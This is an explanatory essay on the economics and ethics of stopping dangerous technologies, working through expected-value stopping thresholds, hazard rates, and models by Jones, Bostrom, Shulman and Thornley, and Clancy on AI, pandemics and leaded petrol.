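# When should a technology be stopped? Criteria for negative expected value and catastrophic risk

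## What does it mean for a technology to be net harmful?

When to stop developing a technology is a question for economics, risk regulation and moral philosophy. Most technologies do some harm, and societies keep developing them because the benefits are larger. In a few cases, people have argued that the harm had come to outweigh the benefit, or that the chance of disaster was too large to accept. These cases include the lead additive in petrol, particle colliders, experiments on dangerous viruses and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

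The usual starting point is *expected value*, the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A venture with a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 units and a 10 percent chance of losing 50 has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4 units. Under expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice, the right option is the one with the highest expected value. *Rational decision making in medicine* gives the example of a doctor choosing the treatment with the most expected years of healthy life. A line of development is therefore *net harmful* when its expected value is lower than that of the best available alternative, even if it is positive. If a slower version of the same venture were worth 6 units, going ahead at full speed for 4 would be net harmful.

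### Alternatives and baselines

Whether a technology is net harmful depends heavily on the alternatives. The economist Matt Clancy, in his newsletter *New Things Under the Sun*, points out that besides "full steam ahead" and "stop", a government can slow a line of development, pause it until some condition holds, or redirect it. His example of redirection is a 2012 model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which unchecked use of fossil fuels ends in a climate catastrophe. Carbon taxes and research subsidies shift researchers to renewable energy until it overtakes fossil fuels, after which the policies are no longer needed. If the model has no good substitute for fossil fuels, they are just as dirty but giving them up costs far more, because the best policy then involves permanently slowing economic growth or even ending it.

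The value of a technology as a whole also differs from the value of its next step. Suppose a technology has already brought 1,000 units of benefit, and the next version would add 10 units of expected benefit and 15 of expected harm. That version is net harmful even though the total would stay well above zero, because the 1,000 units don't depend on whether it is built. Conversely, a technology with a bad record may have a next step that is well worth taking, such as adding a safety device. If a step makes later steps more likely, its value has to include theirs.

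Advances within a field can also be sped up or slowed separately. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic model of technological danger, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) note that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding or slowing research across the board.

To value any of these options, an analyst needs a *counterfactual baseline*, a forecast of what would happen if the developer stopped, including what others would then do. American regulators make a closely related forecast. Circular A-4, the federal guidance on cost-benefit analysis, encourages agencies to predict what the world would look like without a proposed rule. Hay and Xie (2023) compared the 2003 version with a draft revision and found that both recommend using this "no-action" baseline and allowing for changes in markets, other regulations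 and compliance. When the rule is a ban, the agency's baseline is the world where development continues, so its comparison is the developer's with the sign reversed.

A common mistake is to assume that the baseline carries no risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that forgoing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would not be safe. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and other dangerous technologies are on the way. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) similarly criticise economic models that treat stagnation as perfectly safe, because standing still has its own dangers if any risky technology already exists.

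The objection is sound, but deaths in the baseline count in favour of continuing only to the extent that continuing would prevent them. The 170,000 daily deaths weigh heavily in Bostrom's comparison because he expects superintelligence to cure ageing; someone who doubts that would count far fewer of them. The comparison should also include the option of building superintelligence later, rather than only now or never.

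### The stopping rule

Take the simplest case, with two options and two possible states of the world. If the technology turns out to be harmful, continuing loses an amount L compared with stopping. If it turns out not to be, continuing gains an amount G. Let p be the probability that it is harmful. The expected loss from continuing is p × L and the expected gain is (1 − p) × G, so stopping is better when

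p × L > (1 − p) × G, which rearranges to p > G/(G + L).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If the loss would be 99 times the gain, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent.

| Size of the loss compared with the gain | Stop if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50 percent |
| 9 times | 10 percent |
| 99 times | 1 percent |
| 999 times | 0.1 percent |

A person can think a technology is very probably safe and still have good reason to stop it. If the possible loss is 99 times the possible gain, being 98 percent confident that the technology is safe is not enough.

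Doctors call the same rule the threshold model. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. If stopping a technology corresponds to treating the patient, B is the loss avoided, H is the gain forgone, and the two formulas are identical.

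Another warning in the medical literature is about counting the same thing twice. The formula requires the probability and the stakes to be independent, and Djulbegovic and colleagues show that doctors can break this condition when they define a disease by the events that the treatment is meant to prevent. A similar mistake is easy to make with a technology. Suppose an engineered virus has a 10 percent chance of being transmissible, and a transmissible one has a 20 percent chance of causing a pandemic with a loss of 1,000 units. An analyst can set p at 10 percent and L at 200, or p at 2 percent and L at 1,000, and the expected loss is 20 units either way. Setting p at 2 percent and L at 200 counts the 20 percent chance twice and gives an expected loss of only 4 units.

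A second warning is that the threshold depends on values. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a term for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment relative to the disease. In the 99-to-1 case, an analyst who doubles the weight on the loss halves the threshold, to about 0.5 percent.

The formula also leaves out the option of finding out more first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), in which the physicians Pauker and Kassirer set out the approach, derives two thresholds for a doctor who can also order a test. Even with trial data to supply the inputs, clinicians have not widely adopted the simple model, partly because its thresholds look implausibly far from the ones they act on. For a technology without precedent there are no trials, and G, L and p are all estimates. The rule still shows how confident someone would have to be to justify a decision. It does not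 settle how to proceed when p is in dispute and a technology looks net harmful on some defensible assumptions but not on others.

### Expected harm and catastrophic risk

Negative expected value is one reason to stop a technology. Another is that continuing would add too much *catastrophic risk* or *existential risk*. Either reason can apply without the other. Catastrophic risk is the probability of harm on the scale of many millions of deaths or worse. Existential risk is the probability of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

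The lead in petrol was net harmful by a wide margin, though the petrol engine itself may have been worth having. Fuel companies sold leaded petrol from 1922, because the additive improved engine performance, until Algeria's service stations stopped in July 2021. The UN Environment Programme's press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) gives an estimate that the ban prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year and saves 2.45 trillion dollars. The dollar figure needs some caution because it comes from a 2010 study and a fall in crime is among its main components, according to Dawn's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*. The damage to children is better documented. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that more than 170 million living Americans had high exposure as small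 children, and that the cumulative loss was about 824 million IQ points as of 2015. The benefit of adding lead was modest by comparison, since most rich countries had banned leaded petrol by the 1980s and their citizens kept driving.

Leaded petrol must have killed many millions of people over the decades, so the number of deaths does not distinguish it from a catastrophic risk. The difference is that its harm was steady and almost certain, and each country could end its own share by changing the fuel. No additional year of use carried a chance of a single disaster that would kill millions at once or end civilisation.

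The reverse case is a technology with a small chance of disaster and large benefits. If the loss would be 99 times the gain and the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, continuing has positive expected value, because the expected gain is about ten times the expected loss. But continuing also exposes everyone to that chance of catastrophe, which many people would refuse. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, a society willingly accepts a much larger risk, a large chance of extinction, in return for faster growth.

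Catastrophe is already part of L, but there are two reasons to test for it separately. First, the expected-value test allows any risk of catastrophe short of certainty if the benefit is large enough. Second, the expected-value test requires a value for everything a catastrophe would destroy, and people disagree about that value by orders of magnitude. A limit on the probability of catastrophe does not require that value. However, a society that keeps strictly to such a limit will turn down some gambles that are worth taking on average.

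In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how fast AI companies should go, and reports customers' losses and the risk of catastrophe separately, without converting one into the other. Under one safety-first policy, customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, and the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The 75 percent is a judgement Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the example is more useful for how it presents the trade-off than for its numbers.

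### Risk over time

A lasting danger is measured by its *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At 1 percent a month, the hazard over a year adds up to 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because each later month adds risk only if no catastrophe has happened before it. At the same monthly rate, the probability is about 45 percent over five years and about 70 percent over ten.

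The figure of 1 percent a month comes from the AI Futures Project. Gan cites its suggestion to cap the existential risk that each leading AI company may incur, for example at that level. Because the cap applies to each company separately, three companies working at the limit, with independent risks, would together produce about a 30 percent chance of existential catastrophe in a year.

If a stopping rule uses a hazard rate, the gain and the probability have to cover the same period. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe is 99 times the gain from a month of progress. For a decision about one month, the threshold is 1 percent. For a decision about a year, the gain is twelve times as large and the loss is the same, so the threshold is 12/(12 + 99), or about 11 percent. Comparing a monthly risk with a yearly benefit would make some technologies look acceptable when they should be stopped.

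Hazards can also be divided into *state hazards*, which build up with time spent at a given level of technology, and *step hazards*, which come with each advance to a new level, however quickly or slowly it happens. The distinction appears to originate in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The forum's entry gives asteroids as an example of a state hazard, because a collision becomes more likely the longer humanity goes without a defence. Bostrom's heart patient faces both kinds, with a small risk on each day of waiting and a large one during the operation.

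The effect of a slowdown depends on whether state hazard or step hazard is larger. As Gan explains, spreading the same advances over more months adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, while a pause removes step hazard for as long as it lasts but lets state hazard continue. Suppose, for illustration, that state hazard is 0.1 percent a month and one coming advance carries a step hazard of 5 percent. The total risk is about 6.1 percent if the step is taken after one year and 7.3 percent if it is taken after two. If researchers use the extra year to halve the step hazard, the total falls to 4.8 percent.

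*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies this trade-off to superintelligence. Delay gives researchers more time to make the system safe, but other dangers accumulate in the meantime. The paper makes the strong assumption that the arrival of superintelligence is a single step, after which total risk would probably stop rising, because either the catastrophe would have happened or the AI could prevent all further ones. In Gan's model, by contrast, a powerful system keeps adding state hazard for as long as it is in use.

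The harm from waiting depends on how high the background hazard is, and nature contributes very little to it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of extinction from natural causes is less than one in 870,000 a year. A century's delay would therefore add a natural extinction risk of less than about one in 8,700. An argument that delay endangers humanity's survival has to rest on human-made dangers.

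### Whose interests count

G and L are sums over people, so the analyst has to decide whom to count. National governments often count mainly their own people. The preamble to the 2023 draft of Circular A-4 from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) notes that the primary analysis of a regulation can often focus on effects on US citizens and residents. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the final version, from the same year, also counted effects on noncitizens abroad in some cases. A peer reviewer, in *Advice on Guidance*, wanted the primary analysis limited to people within the country's borders.

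The choice of whose gains and losses to count can reverse a verdict even when the facts stay the same. Imagine a technology whose worldwide loss would be 49 times its worldwide gain, so that it is net harmful if the probability of harm exceeds 2 percent. One country would receive 40 percent of the gain but, with a twentieth of the world's population, suffer only 5 percent of the loss. If it counts only its own people, its threshold is about 14 percent. At a 5 percent probability of harm, the country should therefore continue, while the world should want it to stop. The threshold can be even higher for a smaller group of beneficiaries. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum post about advanced AI whose author calls such estimates very speculative, concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should take riskier gambles than humanity as a whole.

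Even if we count everyone alive, their interests conflict. As Bostrom notes, the old and the ill lose most from waiting for a medical breakthrough, while the young and healthy can be more patient. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only existing people and finds that, on that basis, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. It also cites his 2003 work, in which very long delays can be optimal if they lower existential risk and the interests of possible future generations count too. A fifty-year delay denies the entire benefit to someone who will die within forty years, but only slightly postpones it for later generations, who would lose everything if humanity went extinct. Bostrom does not claim to have settled which view is right, and he warns in the forum version of the paper that a judgement of the best timing all things considered would have to include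 factors the paper leaves out.

The interests of future people can also be a reason not to halt a technology. If the present level of technology is itself dangerous, a halt that keeps the world at that level could harm them too.

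## How much risk of catastrophe can benefits justify?

A society that weighs faster growth against extinction has to measure both in the same unit. Economists already put a money value on small risks to life, which they infer from what people pay for safer products and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses such a value to calculate how long a society should use a technology that makes it rich but might kill everyone. He writes about AI, but the algebra would fit any such technology. The figures come from his November 2023 working paper. A journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* and is the better source for exact numbers.

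### Trading growth for risk

Suppose the society uses the technology for T years. Consumption per person starts at c₀ and grows at a rate g, so it reaches c = c₀e^(gT). Each year of use carries a hazard rate δ of extinction, so the chance of surviving all T years is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume c for ever. If u(c) is the utility of a year of life at consumption c, and being dead counts as zero, expected welfare is proportional to

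e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

The number of people and the rate at which they discount the future multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best choice of T.

Now consider one more year of use. It brings a chance δ of losing everything, at an expected cost of δ × u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit of consumption is worth u′(c), the marginal utility. The society should stop when the cost has caught up with the gain:

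δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c), which rearranges to u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left-hand side, v(c), is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption per person. The right-hand side, g/δ, is the growth gained per unit of risk. As long as v(c) is below g/δ, another year is worth the risk.

Jones values the life of an American 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Annual consumption per person is around $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6.

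In his example, the technology raises growth to 10 percent a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, so g/δ is 10. The value of a year of life, v, is only 6, so the society should start using the technology. But v rises as people get richer, and the society should stop when v reaches 10. If the annual risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is already below v, so the society should stop at once. At the current v, the technology is worth using only if the annual risk is below 10/6, or about 1.7 percent. He describes the 1 and 2 percent figures as "completely made up", and expert opinion on AI easily spans both.

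### The curvature of utility

How long the society should continue depends on how fast v rises, which depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Jones uses a standard family of utility functions with a single parameter, γ. When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much.

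If today's consumption is set at 1, log utility gives u(c) = v(c) = 6 + ln c. v(c) reaches 10 when ln c = 4, or when consumption has grown 55-fold. By comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. At 10 percent growth a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, so a society with log utility should accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

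When γ is 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c and v(c) = 7c − 1, so v reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption has grown by only 57 percent and the total risk is about 4 percent. When γ is 3, the best period is 2.4 years and the total risk is about 2 percent.

Expected utility, which is 6 today in both cases, helps explain the gap. With log utility, 40 years of use raises it to 0.67 × 10 = 6.7. With γ at 2, the same 40 years lowers it to 0.67 × 6.98 = 4.7, because utility can never rise above 7 however rich people become. The average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum, so no increase in wealth is worth a large chance of losing that.

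The same reasoning suggests that rich and poor people will disagree about how much risk to accept. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5, which puts their dividing line at an annual risk of 4 percent rather than 1.7 percent. Jones therefore expects poorer people to be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards.

### A single gamble

In the simple model, consumption stands still unless the society uses the technology, and ordinary mortality plays no part. Jones's second model corrects both. Without the technology, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. Adopting it brings a one-time risk of extinction, followed by faster growth if humanity survives. The *break-even risk*, the probability of catastrophe at which expected benefits and expected losses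 are equal, is

1 − (welfare without the technology)/(welfare with it, if all goes well).

| Curvature (γ) | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10 percent growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35.0 percent | 93.4 percent | 57.2 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29.0 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent |

In the column for infinite consumption, the result for γ = 2 reflects a limit on how much welfare wealth can provide. With future years discounted, his equations give a total welfare of 325 units at 2 percent growth and 341.7 at 10 percent, so the break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. Infinite consumption from tomorrow would raise the total only to the maximum of 350. Growth at 2 percent already provides 93 percent of that maximum, so the technology can add at most the remaining 7 percent.

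With log utility or anything less curved, by contrast, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing. Choosing γ based on what it implies about extinction risk would be circular, but he can also point to a large economic literature that uses values of γ above 1.

### Longer lives

Halving mortality, which would raise life expectancy to 200 years, matters far more than wealth. It raises the break-even risk from 4.9 to 29.0 percent when γ is 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent when γ is 3. Jones's explanation is that reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as existential risk. An extra year of life adds the full utility of being alive, whereas extra consumption only improves years that are already good. In the example with γ = 2, the ceiling on welfare rises from 350 units to 467. Faster growth then adds little, since halving mortality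 with growth still at 2 percent would give a break-even risk of about 26 percent.

The verdict therefore depends mostly on the size of the medical gain, which nobody knows. Halving mortality is an assumption, chosen to show the effect. If mortality fell by a tenth instead, the same equations would give a break-even risk of about 10 percent. The equations also keep mortality without the technology at 1 percent forever, so any medical progress that would happen anyway reduces the gain.

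Longevity is also the centre of a model that Bostrom sets out in the paper that compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery. He begins with a choice between launching it now and never launching it, and leaves the best date to later models. The measure is the average number of years that people now alive have left. Global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age a little over 30, so he puts this at 40 years. If superintelligence succeeds, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's mortality at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. That is about 0.07 percent a year, and 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

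(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97 percent.

This calculation uses the same stopping rule, G/(G + L), with a loss of 40 years and a gain of 1,360, which gives a break-even risk of 97.1 percent. If success meant only 60 years instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. Bostrom also considers life getting better, not just longer. If each later year were worth twice a present one, the two break-even risks would rise to 98.6 and 66.7 percent.

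The 97 percent is a limit on the chance that everyone dies. Bostrom thinks the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher still, since a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. A reader of the forum version of his paper countered that AI could leave many people in inescapable servitude, which would be worse than death. If failure were as bad as present life is good, the loss would be twice the loss from death. The 97 percent would hardly change, but the 33 percent would fall to 20, and Jones's 4.9 percent to about 2.5.

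### How much depends on the benefits

The go/no-go model's two results, 97 and 33 percent, differ only because the assumed benefits differ. Another reader complained that 1,400 years looked arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. He added that in his fuller models, which include discounting and diminishing returns to longer life, launching immediately is not the best choice except at extreme settings, even if people could live for a billion years.

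The first and sixth rows of the table are his own results, and the others come from applying his formulas to different assumptions. In rows where only some people gain, the rest keep their 40 years.

| Assumption | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years instead of 40 | 97 percent |
| The same, but one person in ten gains | 77 percent |
| The same, but one person in a hundred gains | 25 percent |
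| 1,400 years instead of 40, discounted at 3 percent a year | 44 percent |
| Discounted, and one person in ten gains | 7 percent |
| 60 years instead of 40 | 33 percent |
| 60 years instead of 50 | 17 percent |

The rows in which one person in ten gains also apply to a one-in-ten chance that everyone gains. So someone who gives superintelligence a 10 percent chance of delivering such medicine, and who discounts the future at 3 percent, should accept an extinction risk of up to 7 percent rather than 97. At that discount rate, even eternal life for everyone would raise the limit only from 44 to 45 percent. How long people live after success therefore matters much less than how likely success is and how many people benefit. One of Bostrom's readers pointed out that if only billionaires could afford the treatment, average life expectancy would hardly change.

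Diminishing returns to life itself have a smaller effect. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. But the curvature he takes from health economics is only 0.26, far below the 2 or 3 economists often use for consumption. In the undiscounted choice between 40 and 1,400 years, it lowers the break-even risk from 97 to about 93 percent. Economists estimated that curvature from choices about lives of normal length, so it may not apply to lives that last centuries.

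### Extinction and the death of one in ten

To an individual, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a random 10 percent of people, because either way the individual has a 10 percent chance of dying. Jones's planner adds up individual interests and so treats the two as equivalent. Jones acknowledges that many people would not, and that their view could justify lower limits on risk.

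With 8 billion people alive, the certain death of 10 percent of the population and a 10 percent chance of extinction both mean 800 million expected deaths. But after the certain deaths, 7.2 billion survivors could rebuild and have children, whereas extinction would leave no one to do so. The same problem arises when a technology lowers ordinary mortality but raises the risk of extinction. If it took 0.5 percentage points off annual mortality and added 0.5 points to the annual risk of extinction, everyone's chance of dying would stay the same. But extinction would also end the births that normally replace people who die.

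In the go/no-go model in Bostrom's paper, a 97 percent chance of extinction has the same value as killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. One reader objected that nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous, and that anybody who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse. Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching increases life expectancy at risks up to that level, not that such a risk is acceptable. He also thought that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, even when the outcomes match, and that some egalitarians would object to the lottery's unequal results.

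The reply explains why the lottery seems worse than the gamble, but it does not remove the difficulty with extinction. To quantify that difficulty, suppose that extinction is k times as bad as the loss to everyone now alive. The stopping threshold becomes G/(G + kL). If k is 10, Jones's thresholds of 4.9 and 29.0 percent fall to 0.5 and 3.9 percent. Bostrom's falls only from 97 to 77 percent, and k would have to be about 3,400 to bring it down to 1 percent. Because Bostrom's assumed benefit is so large, moderate concern for the future hardly affects the result, and it takes a very large concern to reverse it.

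### Present and future people

The size of k depends on whether it is a loss if future people never exist. Bostrom's model takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only existing people. An *impersonal* view also counts the lives that extinction would prevent, and there could be a great many of them. In a 2013 paper quoted in Häggström's *Full speed ahead!*, Bostrom claimed that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. His claim implies that at least 10 quadrillion lives are at stake, which is 100 million divided by the one-in-100-million reduction in risk.

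Numbers like these make the loss from delay look negligible, which is why Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) could accept very long delays for the sake of safety. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose about a billionth of its value, and cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years. Counting the deaths during the delay does not change this. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people would die in a year, but with 10 quadrillion lives at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 160 million would offset those deaths.

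The argument favours a delay only if waiting lowers total existential risk. On the impersonal view, a launch that would raise total risk is unacceptable, and a launch that would lower it is urgent for the same reason.

Counting future people can raise the break-even risk, a result that surprised Jones. In his model with γ = 2 and infinite consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the break-even risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if mortality stays the same. If the technology also halves mortality, giving more weight to the future raises it from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because all later generations would live longer too. In his simpler example, the same number of people are born every year and everyone lives twice as long, so the population doubles. A planner who adds up welfare without discounting would accept a risk of up to 50 percent to achieve this.

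This result holds only if there is no other way to obtain the longer lives. If humanity could have the same medicine a century later at a lower risk, generations born after that would lose nothing by waiting, and the case for a 50 percent gamble would disappear. Jones says that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further and to apply calculations like his only then.

Moral philosophers dispute which people should count, and the discussion under Bostrom's paper contains most of the arguments. Critics of the person-affecting view said that it makes human extinction unobjectionable as long as the last generation is happy. They added that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have staked everything on very slim chances of immortality. Defenders answered that creating new happy people while existing people suffer is not obviously altruistic. They also objected that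 if every potential person has full weight, the 8 billion people alive today count for almost nothing.

People's concern for the future seems to lie between the two. One commenter quoted a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, asked in the most straightforward way, did not find extinction uniquely bad. Another pointed to rules for nuclear waste that account for effects centuries ahead. Bostrom thought governments come closer to serving existing citizens than all possible people, and noted that they spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for the current population.

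When waiting is an option, even a small concern for later generations can justify a much longer delay. One reader recalculated a case from Bostrom's timing model in which the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work reduces it by 10 percent a year. Purely self-interested people would wait eight months. People willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations would wait 11 years, and they would still expect to live for about 1,000 years. By the model's equations, waiting 11 years instead of eight months cuts the risk at launch from about 19 percent to about 6 percent.

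### Preferences and consent

The harshest criticism of the go/no-go approach comes from Olle Häggström, a mathematician who ranks Bostrom among the main influences on his view of AI. He objects to leaving out future people and to measuring the interests of the living by the length and quality of their lives, since many people care about what happens after they die. He expects that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. This is a plausible guess, not a survey result, but if it is right, a calculation of life-years does not adequately measure what people want.

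Häggström also insists on consent. Even he thinks that requiring it from everyone may go too far, since that would amount to a ban, but he considers a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum. The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a heart patient decides for himself and is the only one who dies if the operation fails, while a developer who launches superintelligence would be deciding for people who had refused consent.

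Bostrom answered similar objections from other readers. He said that the person-affecting view, which he did not endorse, may be one part of a more complex position. He granted that concern for one's children favours waiting, but said that concern for one's parents favours speed. He thought the wish that the world should not end belonged to the separate analysis of existential risk that he had set aside. On consent, he replied that an analyst can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, just as a patient may want to know the odds before deciding.

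This is a sound defence of the calculation but a less convincing defence of the paper, whose conclusion states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy and Russian roulette is not. Häggström complains that Bostrom can always say that the reckless conclusions belong to the calculation and not to him. The paper does state that its analysis supports no particular policy by itself. Häggström worries that policymakers will take the numbers literally, and he has been consistent about this, raising the same worry in a 2016 book about the 2013 claim, which points in the opposite direction.

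A halt would also bind people who had not agreed to it, so requiring consent does not settle the matter in favour of stopping. Some old or ill people would choose the gamble, and a majority vote could deny it to them. Whether imposing a halt is as bad as imposing the risk depends on whether withholding a cure is a harm. The stopping rule gives a forgone gain the same weight as an inflicted loss of the same size. One commenter on Bostrom's paper rejected this, arguing that delaying medical progress only withholds a benefit. Another replied that anyone who dies of cancer because someone blocked the cure has been harmed. If inflicted losses deserve more weight, every break-even risk in these models is too high.

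### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Concern for present people can also be a reason for much more caution than governments show. Carl Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reject the usual *longtermist* argument for preventing disasters, which appeals to the enormous number of possible future people. They say it demands too much. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on the living for tiny reductions in risk. They might, for example, pay researchers large salaries to avoid technologies that are only very slightly dangerous, and voters would not support such a government for long.

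In its place they use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and propose a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, such as better laboratory safety, early detection of pathogens and research on AI safety. They expect the measures to cost less than 400 billion dollars and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

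- A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of under 9 billion, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Among 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At 7 million dollars a life, the lowest value that the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is 1.27 trillion dollars.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7 percent reduces it to 646 billion dollars, which is still well above the cost.

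About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the measures are worth their cost even if we count only the benefits to them. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs. They consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points a better estimate, and with that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

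The weakest input is the reduction in risk. They support it with a thought experiment in which the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of 1,000 worlds that fit what we know about ours. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but it is a judgement, not a measurement. The measures stop being worthwhile if they lower the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points on the cautious figures, or about 0.025 percentage points on the more favourable ones.

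An analyst can use the same prices to judge a dangerous technology. At 11.8 million dollars a life, an extra percentage point of risk of global catastrophe costs each American about 66,000 dollars. In Jones's example, growth of 10 percent instead of 2 would bring each American more than that within six years. By this standard, a one-time risk of 1 percent could be acceptable in return for such growth. The standard is not especially reckless, since Jones's break-even risks with γ at 2 or 3 are higher. But the prices come from choices about risks of around one in 10,000, so they are a poor guide to a risk of one in three, which people might not accept for any amount of money.

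Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. That is plausible while cheap measures remain, such as laboratory safety and pathogen detection, because both policies would recommend them. The policies would differ when the only way to lower the risk further is to give up a technology with very large benefits for people now alive. Forgoing superintelligence, for example, might deprive most living people of centuries of life, if Bostrom is right about the medical advances it would bring. Someone who counts only the living can therefore consistently support every measure on Shulman and Thornley's list and still favour launching superintelligence at a risk that a longtermist would never accept.

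## Can faster progress lower total risk?

Jones and Bostrom each compare a world that adopts one dangerous technology with a world without it. But research that creates a danger often creates protection too. The biology that could help someone engineer a virus also produces vaccines and ways to detect outbreaks early. Faster progress can also shorten a dangerous period if a later technology would end it. A technology that looks too risky by itself may therefore be part of a path that lowers total risk, and a general slowdown may raise that risk.

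### What a year of science is worth

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) weighs the benefits of science as a whole against the danger of engineered pandemics. He imagines pausing all science for one year. People would lose some health and income, but the pause would also delay the start of what he calls the time of perils, when small groups or individuals can design viruses deadlier than any in nature, by a year. He leaves out the dangers of AI, partly because AI progress depends mostly on companies outside academic science.

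He begins with a parent whose child will be born just as the time of perils starts. Let d be the extra chance of dying in each year of it. Delaying it by a year spares the child one year of that risk. The child's death would also prevent the grandchild's life, so the delay is worth 2d lifetimes. The price is a year of science, and because discoveries take decades to spread, only the grandchild pays it. The grandchild loses two things:

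- **Income.** A year of science raises all later incomes by about 0.25 percent. Clancy uses log utility and treats a year of healthy life as worth the same as raising 200 people's incomes by 1 percent for a year. On that scale, the extra income makes each year of life about 0.125 percent better.
- **Health.** World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by 0.338 years annually. Clancy credits science with 56 percent of the rise, or 0.19 years, which is 0.26 percent of a lifetime.

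The loss is about 0.39 percent of a lifetime, so the delay is worthwhile if 2d is larger than that, which puts the break-even value of d at about 0.2 percent a year.

The full model adds up everyone's welfare over time. The danger starts after 15 years, but the benefits of science take 74 years. A discovery takes 20 years to become technology in rich countries, and the technology takes another 54 to reach the average person in the world. Clancy also assumes a 2 percent chance each year that the world changes so much, for example through AI, that past trends no longer hold. This works like a 2 percent discount rate.

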